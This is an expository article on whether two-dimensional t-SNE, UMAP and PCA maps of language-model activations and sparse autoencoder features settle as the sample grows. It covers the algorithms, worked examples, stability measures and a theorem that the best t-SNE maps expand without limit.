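# Do low-dimensional maps of neural network activations become stable as the sample grows?

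## How a two-dimensional map of activations is made

A map of neural network activations is a scatter plot in which each dot represents one vector of numbers from inside the network. The vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, so an algorithm has to place the dots in two dimensions, usually so that vectors close together in the original space become dots close together on the page. Researchers use these maps to look for groups and gradations among the things a language model represents. Whether a map would keep its shape with ten or a hundred times as many vectors depends a good deal on how the algorithm works. The two main algorithms are t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection). Damrich, Böhm and colleagues (2022), in *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning*, call them the de facto standard for visualising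 high-dimensional data.

### Activations, features and two kinds of map

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. The activation depends on context, so "bank" has a different activation in a sentence about rivers than in a sentence about loans.

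The single entries of an activation are hard to interpret. The usual explanation, which Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, set out for a general audience, is superposition: a model often has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so each entry takes part in several concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. Its encoder f turns an activation h into a much longer vector z in which few entries differ from zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as b + Dz. A common training objective, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, write it, is to minimise the average of

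‖h − b − D f(h)‖² + λ Ω(z)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises codes that are not sparse, and λ sets their relative weight. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, called a feature. To name a feature, researchers typically collect the passages that activate it and ask another language model what the passages have in common. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who surveyed 138 studies, stress that the model may not use a feature in its own computation, even if the feature has a clear description.

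This gives two kinds of map. In a token map, each dot is the activation of one token in one context, and running more text through the model adds more dots. In a feature map, each dot is one feature, so the size of the SAE's dictionary fixes the number of dots. Hussein and colleagues show a UMAP picture of 16,384 features from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. Getting more dots would require training a larger SAE, which produces a different dictionary that may not contain the old features. "As the sample grows" therefore applies directly to token maps but only loosely to feature maps. Some feature maps do not use the directions. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) had a language model write a short explanation of each of 36,864 features and placed the dots by the similarity of those texts.

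### t-SNE, step by step

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008, in a paper that the journal Computo reissued in 2023 as *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. t-SNE takes n vectors x_1, …, x_n and returns n positions y_1, …, y_n on the page.

The first step turns distances into affinities. Put a Gaussian bell curve on the point x_i and ask how likely x_i would be to pick x_j as its neighbour if it picked in proportion to the height of the curve:

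p(j|i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k≠i exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²)

For a fixed i these numbers add up to one. Close points get large values and distant points get values that are practically zero.

Each point has its own bandwidth σ_i, which is the width of the curve. The user chooses a perplexity, and the program searches for the σ_i that produces it. Perplexity is 2 to the power H, where H is the entropy of the numbers p(j|i) in bits. If p(j|i) were equal for 30 points and zero for the rest, the perplexity would be 30, which is why people describe it as the effective number of neighbours. The original paper gives 5 to 50 as the typical range, and most current programs default to 30.

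Individual bandwidths largely remove differences in density before the map is drawn, because the search gives points in crowded regions a narrow curve and points in sparse regions a wide one. *InfoClus* (2025), a paper on explaining the clusters in such maps, notes that this can lead to counterintuitive distortions.

The bandwidth also depends on the sample size n, and the later theory relies on this. If the perplexity stays at 30 as n grows, the 30 effective neighbours lie closer to x_i, so the bandwidth shrinks. Murray and Pickarski (2024), in *Large data limits and scaling laws for tSNE*, give the rate as n^(−1/d), where d is the dimension of the region that the data fill. A hundred times more points make the bandwidth ten times smaller if the data are two-dimensional, but only about 1.6 times smaller if they are ten-dimensional.

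Next, t-SNE makes the affinities symmetric:

p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

These numbers add up to one over all ordered pairs. An outlier's affinities p(j|i) also sum to one, however far it is from the other points, so the averaging ensures that they still affect where its dot is placed.

The positions on the page get affinities too, from a different curve:

q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)^(−1) / Σ_k≠l (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)^(−1)

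This is the Student t-distribution, which gives t-SNE its "t". It falls off far more slowly than a Gaussian, and van der Maaten and Hinton chose it to deal with what they called the crowding problem. Eleven points can all be equally far from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can on a page. More generally, a high-dimensional space has far more room at a moderate distance from a point than a page does. The slower fall-off lets t-SNE show moderate original distances as much larger distances on the page, which opens gaps between groups.

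The algorithm then looks for positions that make the q_ij resemble the p_ij. Its measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ_ij p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

which is zero when the two sets of affinities agree and positive otherwise. The measure is lopsided on purpose. A pair with a large p_ij that ends up far apart costs a lot. A pair with a tiny p_ij that ends up close together costs little, because p_ij multiplies the logarithm. Calder, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization*, regard this as the point of the design: the method protects near neighbours and tolerates distortion at larger scales.

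Minimising the divergence is a matter of gradient descent. Starting from some initial layout, the program repeatedly moves every dot a small step against the gradient

∂KL/∂y_i = 4 Σ_j (p_ij − q_ij)(y_i − y_j) / (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)

so that y_i moves towards y_j when p_ij exceeds q_ij and away from it otherwise. The original procedure ran for 1,000 steps, with a momentum term that carries over part of the previous movement.

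The map depends partly on the starting layout, because the objective has many local minima and different starts can end in different maps. Van der Maaten and Hinton placed the dots at random in a tiny blob, whereas many people now start from a shrunken linear projection of the data. The map also depends on early exaggeration, which means multiplying all the p_ij by a constant during the first part of the descent. Dots that belong together then contract into tight clumps with empty space between them, and the clumps can move past one another into a better overall arrangement. The 2008 recipe used a factor of 4 for 50 steps. Modern programs use 12 for 250 steps, according to *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (Böhm, Berens and Kobak, 2020).

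### Four points by hand

Four points, A, B, C and D, can be placed in three-dimensional space so that A and B are one unit apart, C and D are one unit apart, and every other pair is two units apart. A flat drawing cannot reproduce all six distances.

With the perplexity set to 2, the search returns σ = 0.88 for every point, because each has the same set of distances to the other three. A's affinity is 0.773 for B and 0.114 for each of C and D. Symmetrising adds the two affinities for each pair and divides the sum by 2n = 8, which gives p = 0.193 for the pairs AB and CD and p = 0.028 for the other four.

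The drawing starts from a unit square, with A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0), C at (0, 1) and D at (1, 1). (A real run would start from a much tighter blob, but the square keeps the arithmetic short.) The term 1/(1 + distance²) is 1/2 along a side and 1/3 along a diagonal, and the terms sum to 16/3 over all ordered pairs. So q is 0.094 for the sides and 0.063 for the diagonals. A and B should be closer because 0.193 is above 0.094, while A and C should be further apart because 0.028 is below it. The gradient at A is (−0.153, 0.176), so one step of size 1 against it moves A to (0.153, −0.176). The other three dots move as mirror images. The distance from A to B drops to 0.69, the distance from A to C grows to 1.35, and the divergence falls from 0.33 to 0.15.

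The divergence reaches zero, its best possible value, when A sits exactly on top of B, C sits exactly on top of D, and the two pairs are 2.41 units apart. This layout turns the original distances of 1 and 2 into 0 and 2.41, so a map can have a perfect score and still show wrong distances. This happens because t-SNE matches affinities, and it uses one curve to turn distances into affinities in the original space and another curve on the map. Four points are an extreme case, but the mechanism is general.

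### Attraction and repulsion

The theory in later sections uses the same objective in a rearranged form. Write T for the embedding map, the function that sends each original point x_i to its position y_i = T(x_i). Taking the logarithm in the divergence apart, as Murray and Pickarski do, splits it into three pieces:

KL = D + A[T] + R[T]

A[T] = (1/n) Σ_ij p(j|i) log(1 + |T(x_i) − T(x_j)|²)

R[T] = log Σ_i≠j 1 / (1 + |T(x_i) − T(x_j)|²)

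D depends only on the data, so it has no influence on which map is best. A is the attraction. It is an average over each point's neighbours of how far away the map has put them, and it would be smallest if all the dots sat in one place. R is the repulsion. It falls without bound as the dots spread out. (Some papers average over pairs inside R where this version sums. That shifts R by an amount that depends on n alone.)

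For the four points, D is −2.08 and the other pieces are as follows.

| Layout | A to B | A to C | Attraction | Repulsion | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| After one step | 0.69 | 1.35 | 0.56 | 1.67 | 0.15 |
| Pairs merged | 0.00 | 2.41 | 0.44 | 1.64 | 0.00 |

The original vectors affect the attraction through p(j|i), but the repulsion, R, is calculated only from positions on the page. Böhm and colleagues find it remarkable that a force calculated without the original vectors has so much influence on how the picture looks. They demonstrate this influence by keeping the exaggeration factor on for the whole run, which strengthens the attraction.

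One test used artificial data made of 20 round clouds of 1,000 points each in 50 dimensions, lined up along one axis with six standard deviations between neighbouring centres. Standard t-SNE drew 20 separate clusters but did not show the line at all. With an exaggeration of 30, it drew the line, but the clusters almost vanished. Each picture shows something true about the data, but a reader who saw only one would report either separate categories or a continuum, depending on the picture.

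### How UMAP differs

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive their method from topology, but the computation is close to t-SNE's. It first builds a graph that links each point to its k nearest neighbours. The setting for k is n_neighbors, which plays the part of perplexity, and the documentation of UMAP gives 15 as the default. The link from x_i to a neighbour x_j gets the weight

exp(−max(0, dist(x_i, x_j) − r_i) / σ_i)

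where r_i is the distance from x_i to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore always has weight 1, however far away it is. The program picks σ_i so that the k weights add up to log₂ k, about 3.9 for k = 15. If the link has weight a in one direction and b in the other, the combined weight is a + b − ab, the chance that at least one of two independent links exists.

UMAP then compares each combined weight v_ij with a similarity w_ij on the page, which is nearly the same slow-falling curve as in t-SNE. Its stated objective is the cross-entropy, which up to a constant is

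−Σ_ij [v_ij log w_ij + (1 − v_ij) log(1 − w_ij)]

The first part of UMAP's loss pulls linked points together, and the second part pushes unlinked points apart. Unlike t-SNE, UMAP does not divide by a sum over all pairs. By default, it computes the starting layout from the eigenvectors of the neighbour graph. The min_dist setting controls how tightly points can pack together.

The most important difference is a computational shortcut called negative sampling. Computing the push between all pairs would be slow, so each time the program pulls two linked points together, it pushes away from only a few other points picked at random, five by default. With 70,000 points and k = 15, the full objective would require roughly 4,700 pushes per pull. The shortcut weakens repulsion so much that the program ends up minimising a different objective, which Sebastian Damrich and Fred Hamprecht derived in *On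 UMAP's true loss function* (2021). On one dataset, the stated repulsive weights averaged 0.9999, while the largest effective weight was 0.0043. The stated loss rose during much of the run.

This explains why UMAP's clusters look so compact. Böhm and colleagues found that UMAP pictures closely resemble t-SNE pictures with a constant exaggeration of about 4. When they removed the shortcut and computed all the pushes for MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, they had to reduce repulsion to 0.0001 of its stated strength to reproduce the usual UMAP picture. Damrich and colleagues reach the same conclusion by showing that negative sampling acts like t-SNE with the sum over all pairs fixed at the number of pairs divided by the number of random pushes. For MNIST, that value is about 490 million, whereas the sum in an ordinary t-SNE run ends up near 7 million. Linked dots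 have to be much closer together to produce the larger sum.

The effective repulsion in UMAP also shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the sample size n grows. Böhm and colleagues confirmed this rate on subsets of MNIST from 10,000 to 70,000 images. Running UMAP with the same settings on ten times more data therefore reduces the repulsion by a factor of ten.

### Principal component analysis, and how people read the maps

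Principal component analysis (PCA) is the older and simpler alternative. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and plots each point by its coordinates along those two. The projection is linear and has an exact solution that needs no starting layout. Each axis is a direction in the original space, whereas the axes of a t-SNE or UMAP map have no meaning.

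PCA's weakness is that it can leave out most of the variation in the data. In their review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) mapped 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by a 768-entry vector from a language model. The first two principal components held 6.6% of the variance, and the PCA map was a blur. The t-SNE and UMAP maps showed many clusters that matched topics such as video games and mathematics. Across the review's four datasets, t-SNE scored best at preserving local structure, while PCA and another distance-based method scored best at preserving global structure.

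People read these maps quickly and mostly without instruction. They tend to see nearby dots as similar, a patch surrounded by white space as a distinct group, and a long strip as a quantity that changes gradually. De Bodt and colleagues attribute these habits to general principles of human perception. They consider this immediacy useful because a map can reveal something nobody thought to look for, as when their own maps of collections of abstracts revealed clusters of retracted papers. They also warn that a false visual impression is hard to correct, and they recommend treating anything seen in a map as a hypothesis until a separate test confirms it.

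The procedures above suggest that the least reliable features of these maps are the distances between far-apart clusters, which neither objective is designed to preserve, and the densities in t-SNE maps, because t-SNE's bandwidths remove most of the information about density before the layout begins. Both methods give priority to preserving near neighbours, but even there their success is modest. On MNIST, Böhm and colleagues measured how many of a point's 15 nearest neighbours in the original space were still among its 15 nearest on the map. The share was 34% for standard t-SNE and 12% at an exaggeration of 4, the setting that resembles UMAP.

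## What it means for a map to be stable

People who call a map stable may mean any of five things:

- Seed stability: the data stay the same and only the random seed changes. The seed can affect the starting layout and, in UMAP, the random choice of points to push away.
- Perturbation stability: the data change slightly, for example through a little added noise.
- Fresh-sample stability: both maps show n points, but the points are two separate draws from the same source.
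- Subsample stability: one map shows the whole sample and the other shows part of it.
- Consistency: n grows, and the maps approach one fixed map.

A map can pass one of these tests and fail another. PCA uses no random numbers, so changing the seed doesn't change the map. Yet Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026), in *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, found that duplicating a few unusual cells, 1% of the total, drastically changed a PCA map of developing cells from the worm *C. elegans*. The original map showed several branches corresponding to different groups of neurons, but only one was still clearly visible after the duplication.

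The result of a perturbation test depends on the size of the perturbation. In *Clustering stability*, a review of the same problem for clustering algorithms, von Luxburg (2010) warns of "trivial stability", where the data change so little that the algorithm returns the same answer every time, whether or not that answer is good. If the data change too much, the structure may disappear. She adds that the right amount of change is hard to determine in practice.

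Subsampling has a similar problem. Two random subsamples that each contain 90% of the data share about 90% of their points, so their maps agree partly because they show mostly the same points. Smaller subsamples overlap less, but they also have a smaller n, and at a fixed perplexity their maps describe neighbourhoods of a different size from those in the full sample's map.

Fresh samples come closest to the question a reader usually has, which is whether another researcher with other text would get the same map. (For a token map the other text matters, because tokens from one document are not independent draws.) Von Luxburg defines the instability of a clustering method as the expected distance between its results on two fresh samples. The definition carries over to maps. If T_n and T′_n are the embedding maps from two samples of size n, and d measures the difference between two maps, then

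Instab(n) = E[d(T_n, T′_n)]

Consistency is a stronger condition, which requires a fixed map T such that d(T_n, T) goes to zero as n grows. Two maps that are both within ε of T are within 2ε of each other, so a consistent method produces maps that agree across large fresh samples. Such agreement does not imply consistency, because two maps of 10,000 points could agree with each other, and so could two maps of a million points, while the small maps look nothing like the large ones. This is a concern with UMAP because its repulsion weakens as n grows. Calder and colleagues accordingly treat the reproducibility of t-SNE as a question of consistency.

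### Measuring the difference between two maps

Some differences between maps should not count as instability. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) sorts transformations by what they preserve. Shifts, rotations and reflections preserve every distance, and uniform scaling multiplies every distance by the same factor. None of them changes which dots are close together. Stretching one axis more than the other can change that, so it does count as instability.

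Scale is a less obvious case. The t-SNE objective depends on it, but plotting software fits the picture to the screen, so readers rarely notice a map's scale. If we ignore scale, a map that keeps getting larger as n grows still counts as stable, provided its shape settles.

Procrustes distance is what remains after the best alignment. Write the positions of the same n points on two maps as matrices Y and Y′ with n rows and two columns. Shift each map so that its mean is zero, and scale it so that its squared entries sum to one. Then

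d²(Y, Y′) = min_Q ‖YQ − Y′‖² = 2 − 2(s₁ + s₂)

where Q runs over all rotations and reflections, and s₁ and s₂ are the singular values of the 2 × 2 matrix YᵀY′. With this scaling, as *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) notes, d² lies between 0 and 2. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025) uses Procrustes distance to compare UMAP runs from random starting layouts.

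For the unit square from the earlier four-point example, d² is 0 if the whole square rotates by 90 degrees, and 1 if A and B trade places while C and D stay where they are.

Neighbour overlap ignores the overall layout. If N_k(i) and N′_k(i) are the k nearest neighbours of point i on the two maps, then

overlap = (1/n) Σ_i |N_k(i) ∩ N′_k(i)| / k

Some papers use the Jaccard version, which divides the number of shared points by the size of the union of the two lists instead of by k. If two lists of 15 share 10 points, the overlap is 67% but the Jaccard score is 50%.

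The two measures can disagree. Suppose a map shows three compact clusters in a row, and a second run swaps the left cluster with the middle one without changing anything inside them. Nearly all points keep the same neighbours, so the overlap is high, but the Procrustes distance is large because no rotation undoes the swap. If instead the clusters stay in place but the points inside each one change positions, the Procrustes distance can be small while the overlap is low.

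Both measures need the same points on both maps. Fresh samples have no points in common, and standard t-SNE returns positions only for the points it receives. One solution is to add the same reference points to both samples. For clustering, von Luxburg describes training a classifier on each result and using it to label the other sample's points, though she notes that it is unclear what bias this introduces.

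Hasan and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring each map against its own data. They use trustworthiness, which measures the extent to which neighbours on the map are also neighbours in the data, and continuity, which measures the reverse. These scores do not measure stability, however. On the same resampled datasets, distances between dots varied much more in UMAP maps than in t-SNE maps, although the average trustworthiness of the two methods was similar.

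### PCA, where the maps do converge

PCA is a useful reference case because statisticians have worked out its large-sample behaviour in detail. It depends on the data only through the covariance matrix Σ, whose eigenvectors are the axes and whose eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ … are the variances along them. The sample covariance matrix Σ̂ is an average over the points, so it converges to Σ as n grows if the variances are finite.

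The axes converge too if the eigenvalues are separated. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove that the angle θ between a sample axis and the true axis satisfies

sin θ ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / gap

where ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the error and the gap is the distance from the axis's eigenvalue to the nearest other one. The direction of an axis is arbitrary, so a PCA map can come out as a mirror image, which is one reason to ignore reflections.

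The stability of a two-dimensional map depends on the gap between λ₂ and λ₃. If λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, the two axes can turn within their plane, but this only rotates the map. If λ₂ and λ₃ are nearly equal, the plane itself can tilt from sample to sample, which moves the points relative to one another.

The bound covers the worst case. Feng (2026), in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions*, gives the typical error for normally distributed data. The tilt of the second axis towards the third has a variance of approximately

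λ₂λ₃ / (n(λ₂ − λ₃)²)

In three-dimensional data with λ₁ = 10 and λ₃ = 1, the variance is 0.44/n when the gap is wide (λ₂ = 4) and 110/n when it is narrow (λ₂ = 1.1). With 1,000 points, the map's second axis typically tilts away from the true axis by 1.2° in the wide case and 19° in the narrow one. The tilt in the narrow case is sometimes much larger, because in about one sample in fifteen the data happen to vary more along the third direction than along the second, and the map's second axis ends up closer to the third.

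The different kinds of stability give very different numbers for these data. The tilt between two maps is approximately the difference in the covariance of directions 2 and 3, divided by the gap. This gives the typical angles below, though the large ones are only rough.

| Comparison | Wide gap (4 and 1) | Narrow gap (1.1 and 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Same 1,000 points, new seed | 0° | 0° |
| Same 1,000 points, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to every entry | 0.14° | 2.6° |
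| 900 of the 1,000 points against all 1,000 | 0.40° | 6.3° |
| Two fresh samples of 1,000 | 1.7° | 27° |
| Two fresh samples of 100,000 | 0.17° | 2.7° |

Running only the 90% subsample test would underestimate the difference between fresh samples by a factor of four. PCA is consistent in both cases, but with the narrow gap it needs about 250,000 points to match the accuracy it reaches with 1,000 points when the gap is wide, so a proof of consistency is not enough to establish that a particular sample is large enough.

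All this assumes that the vectors have a fixed number of entries. Feng also describes what happens when the number of entries grows along with n. Suppose there are as many entries as points, and the variance is 1 in every direction except one, where it is 3. The first sample axis then stays about 45° away from the true one, however large the sample. If the larger variance is 2 or less, the sample axis ends up at right angles to the true one. A language model's activations have a fixed length, so the classical result applies to a token map once the sample is large enough. But a map of a few thousand activations with a few thousand entries each is closer to the case where both numbers grow together.

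### What exactly converges

"The map converges" can refer to at least four things: the best value of the objective, the embedding map T, the distribution of plotted points, or a statistic such as cluster membership. Some of these can converge without the others, even in PCA.

For example, two normally distributed clouds of equal size in three dimensions might each have variance 1 in every direction, with centres six units apart. The overall variance is then 10 along the line through the centres and 1 in each of the other two directions. PCA's first axis follows the line through the centres. There is no gap between the other two variances, so the second axis points in a different direction for each new sample, even with a billion points.

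The objective converges anyway, because every page that contains the line captures 11 of the 12 units of variance. The distribution of dots also converges, to two round blobs six units apart, because the clouds look the same from every side. Cluster membership converges too, since a cut halfway between the blobs puts about 99.9% of the points with the right cloud. But T does not converge. A point near the top of its blob on one map may be in the middle or at the bottom on the next.

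Some measures can miss a large difference between two maps. When the second axes of two samples are at right angles, d² is only 0.18 on the scale from 0 to 2, because the distance between the blobs dominates it. But for points near the middle of a blob, the two maps share only about 17% of the 15 nearest neighbours with 1,000 points, and under 2% with 100,000.

If T does converge, the distribution of dots converges too, as does any statistic that changes little when the dots move a little. Lists of nearest neighbours can change a lot when the dots move a little. In the earlier PCA example, the tilt between two fresh samples shrinks like 1/√n, but so does the spacing between dots, because more dots fill the same area. Near the centre of the map, the tilt shifts neighbouring dots relative to each other by about a tenth of the radius of a 15-point neighbourhood if the gap is wide, and by about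 twice the radius if it is narrow. These ratios don't change with sample size. So even a consistent method can give lists of 15 neighbours that never settle, although the lists do settle if the number of neighbours, k, grows in proportion to n.

Convergence of the objective is the weakest of the four and often the easiest to prove. Whether the best solutions also converge depends on how many there are. Von Luxburg explains this for k-means, a method that divides data into K clusters by minimising squared distances to the cluster centres. For an idealised version that always finds the best solution, the instability goes to zero as the sample grows if the large-sample objective has one best solution, but not if it has several. For example, with three identical clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle and K = 2, there are three equally good ways to merge two of the clusters. Random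 variation in the sample determines which merge is chosen, so two samples agree only a third of the time. Similarly, in the theorems on t-SNE, a limit for the objective does not by itself imply a limit for the maps.

### Stable maps can be wrong or useless

A map that puts every vector on the same spot is perfectly stable in all five senses, but it shows nothing about the activations. A plot of the first two entries of each activation is deterministic and gives each vector the same position whatever else is in the sample, but there is rarely any reason to care about those two entries.

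A stable result can also be wrong. If two of the three clusters in the triangle move closer together, k-means with K = 2 merges those two in every large sample, so its result is completely stable but has the wrong number of clusters. Maps have the same problem. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (Nylund, Correll and Padilla, 2026) reports UMAP maps of a Gaussian cloud with no clusters that were nearly identical from run to run, and all of them showed spurious dense and sparse areas.

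A more stable map can even be less accurate. On the worm data, Hasan and colleagues tried a robust version of PCA, designed to resist outliers. Its scores barely changed when they duplicated unusual cells, but its trustworthiness and continuity were lower than those of ordinary PCA. A map can also change for the better. Multidimensional scaling, which tries to reproduce all the original distances, scored higher on both measures after the duplication, and the new map showed branches that the original had hidden.

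So it may not matter if T fails to converge. Most readers of a token map want to know which groups there are, not the coordinates of each dot. If the same groups appear in every sample and at every sample size, their arrangement on the page may be unimportant. This is a good defence of claims about groups, and the two round clouds show that it can be correct.

Stability of the groups supports fewer conclusions than people usually draw from a map. It does not show that one cluster lies between two others, that a strip runs from one concept to another, or that two dots inside a cluster are especially similar. The groups must also be defined independently of the picture. Points that share a label fixed in advance may stay together on the map while the visible patches split into more and more pieces as n grows, so the labeled groups persist but a reader who counts patches gets a different number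 each time. Without a limit for the map, agreement between 10,000 and 100,000 points does not guarantee agreement at a million.

The defence is weakest for data that vary continuously. Without separate groups, there is no cluster membership to rely on, and a method that cuts the data in different places in different samples changes the structure the reader is looking at.

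## Why the standard t-SNE objective has no large-sample limit

The best t-SNE maps do not approach a fixed map as the sample grows, whereas PCA maps do, though sometimes slowly. Murray and Pickarski proved the t-SNE result for an averaged version of the objective. As the sample grows, the attraction between neighbours weakens but the repulsion does not, so the best map expands without limit.

### The bandwidth shrinks

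Suppose the data are n independent draws from a bounded region of d-dimensional space, with a density ρ that is neither zero nor infinite anywhere in the region. A Gaussian with bandwidth σ has an effective volume of (2πe)^(d/2) σ^d. The perplexity at a point x is the number of data points in this volume around x, which is about nρ(x)(2πe)^(d/2) σ^d. If the perplexity grows more slowly than n, or stays fixed at a value such as 30, σ must shrink as n grows.

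Murray and Pickarski's Proposition 2.2 makes this exact. Write the perplexity as κnh^d, where κ is a constant and h is a length that depends on n. The proposition requires that h → 0 and nh^d / log n → ∞, which means that the perplexity grows more slowly than n but faster than log n. If the search for the right perplexity returns the bandwidth hσ̂_n(x) at the point x, then

σ̂_n(x) → σ_κ(x) = (1/√(2πe)) (κ/ρ(x))^(1/d)

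with probability one, and uniformly if we stay away from the edge of the region. In plain words, the bandwidth is a common length h, which goes to zero, times a factor that is larger where the data are sparse. For example, a perplexity of √n meets the conditions. For data spread evenly over a unit square, the bandwidth is then about 0.024 with 10,000 points and 0.0077 with a million.

The proposition does not cover a constant perplexity, which most people use. The bandwidth still shrinks as the sample grows, but it does not settle to a function of the density. With 30 effective neighbours, the local spacing of the points is as irregular, relative to its size, in a sample of a million as in one of 10,000.

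### The attraction fades

The averaged objective replaces the sums over data points with averages over the whole distribution, and the random bandwidths with hσ_κ(x). Its two parts are

A_h[T] = E[log(1 + |T(x) − T(x′)|²)], with x′ a random neighbour of x

R[T] = log E[1 / (1 + |T(x) − T(x′)|²)], with x′ independent of x

A random neighbour here means a draw from the data distribution after weighting it by the Gaussian curve around x.

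If a smooth map stretches distances by at most a factor L, its attraction is at most L² times the mean squared distance between a point and its random neighbour, because log(1 + z) is never more than z. For a Gaussian in d dimensions, that mean is about d·h²σ_κ². So as the bandwidth h shrinks, the attraction of a fixed smooth map falls at least as fast as h², while the repulsion doesn't depend on h.

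This changes which map is best. The unit square is again an example, with the maps restricted to enlarged copies of it. A perplexity of about 17 corresponds to a bandwidth of 0.01 with 10,000 points and 0.001 with a million.

| Side of the map | Repulsion | Attraction (bandwidth 0.01) | Total | Attraction (bandwidth 0.001) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.0002 | −0.25 | 0.000002 | −0.25 |
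| 10 | −2.45 | 0.02 | −2.43 | 0.0002 | −2.45 |
| 100 | −6.12 | 0.92 | −5.19 | 0.02 | −6.10 |
| 1,000 | −10.22 | 4.75 | −5.47 | 0.92 | −9.30 |
| 10,000 | −14.49 | 9.33 | −5.16 | 4.75 | −9.74 |

Enlarging the map always improves the repulsion term, and it barely worsens the attraction term until neighbours are about one unit apart. The best enlarged copy has a side of about 370 units with the wider bandwidth and about 5,000 with the narrower one.

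The same trade-off occurs in actual runs. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, placed 2,000 points along a straight line in three dimensions and ran t-SNE with a perplexity of 5. Drawing that line on the page gives an attraction of 0.00003 and a repulsion of −1.12. The map that t-SNE found from a random start had an attraction of 0.86 and a repulsion of −6.34. The attraction in the faithful drawing is already almost zero, so the optimiser can improve the total only by pushing dots apart.

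### The theorem and why it holds

Let h_n → 0, and let T_n be a map that minimises A_h[T] + R[T] at h = h_n. By Theorem 2.3, no bounded map T* satisfies T_n(x) → T*(x) for every x. In other words, the dots do not all settle into final positions on a page of finite size.

The proof compares the best map with a simple map that plots the first two coordinates of each vector, enlarged by a factor of h^(−1/2). The enlargement multiplies squared distances by 1/h, so the attraction is at most a constant times h²/h = h, which goes to zero. The repulsion goes to minus infinity because almost all pairs of dots move ever further apart. The total for the simple map therefore goes to minus infinity, and so does the total for the best map, which can be no higher.

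If the best maps converged to some T*, their repulsion would converge to R[T*], which is finite. The attraction is never negative, so the total could not go to minus infinity, which is a contradiction.

(The published proof enlarges T* itself instead of S. That fails if T* puts a sizeable share of the points on a single spot, because enlarging the map leaves them there. Using S repairs the step, and the theorem stands.)

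It also follows from the comparison that the repulsion of the best maps goes to minus infinity, since the attraction is never negative. The average of 1/(1 + distance²) over pairs of dots on the map therefore goes to zero, and so does the share of pairs closer than any fixed distance, such as 100 units.

Any fixed set of data points still has a best map, meaning a layout with the lowest possible divergence, as Jeong and Wu (2024) proved in *Convergence analysis of t-SNE as a gradient flow for point cloud*. Their bound on the size of the layout depends on n, so it does not rule out the layout growing with the sample.

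If we ignore scale, growth alone does not count as instability, and the theorem does not address whether the shape settles after rescaling.

### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem is about the averaged objective, but t-SNE minimises the original one. Murray and Pickarski suspect that the same result holds for the original. Haridas and Murray (Ryan Murray is an author of both papers) say that the averaging swaps several limits without justification, so it does not directly prove anything about the original objective. They call the limits of minimisers at realistic perplexities a "challenging, open problem".

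The comparison with S also works on the actual sums if the average squared distance from a point to its neighbours, weighted by p(j|i), goes to zero. Under the same assumptions about the data, this happens whenever the perplexity becomes a vanishing share of n, as it does when the perplexity is fixed at 30. The best maps of real samples therefore also spread apart without limit as n grows. It is harder to determine whether anything else about these maps converges.

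The theorem also covers only the size of the best map, not of the map a program returns. Gradient descent stops at a local minimum or after a set number of steps. The available pictures still agree with the theory. Calder and colleagues reproduce t-SNE maps of points on a sphere at several sample sizes, and the maps get larger as n grows.

If the perplexity is a fixed fraction of the sample size n, the bandwidth does not go to zero, so the argument does not apply. This is one of the settings in which a limit exists.

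### How much this matters for activations

The speed of the effect depends heavily on the dimension. At a constant perplexity, h is proportional to n^(−1/d), so h² is proportional to n^(−2/d). The table shows the effect of increasing the sample from 10,000 to a million points, and the sample size at which h² falls to a hundredth of its starting value.

| Dimension d | h² at 1,000,000 points, relative to 10,000 | Points needed for a 100-fold fall |
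|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 1 million |
| 5 | 0.16 | 1 billion |
| 10 | 0.40 | 100 trillion |
| 20 | 0.63 | 10²⁴ |

If the perplexity grows like √n, h² shrinks even more slowly. Between 10,000 and a million points, it falls only to 0.1 of its initial value for d = 2 and to 0.63 for d = 10.

For activations, the relevant d is the intrinsic dimension. If a layer's activations filled a space of 4,096 dimensions, h² would change by about 0.2% between 10,000 and a million tokens, and the theorem would not matter in practice. If they vary in about ten directions, the same increase in sample size reduces the attraction of a fixed smooth map by 60%, and the best map should become about 1.6 times as wide, a change that is easy to miss.

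If two maps of activations look alike at 10,000 and at a million tokens, that is weak evidence of a limit, because with d = 10 a hundredfold increase in the sample produces very little of the drift that the theorem describes. For the same reason, the theorem is a poor reason to dismiss a particular map, since the drift may be negligible at any sample size anyone will use.

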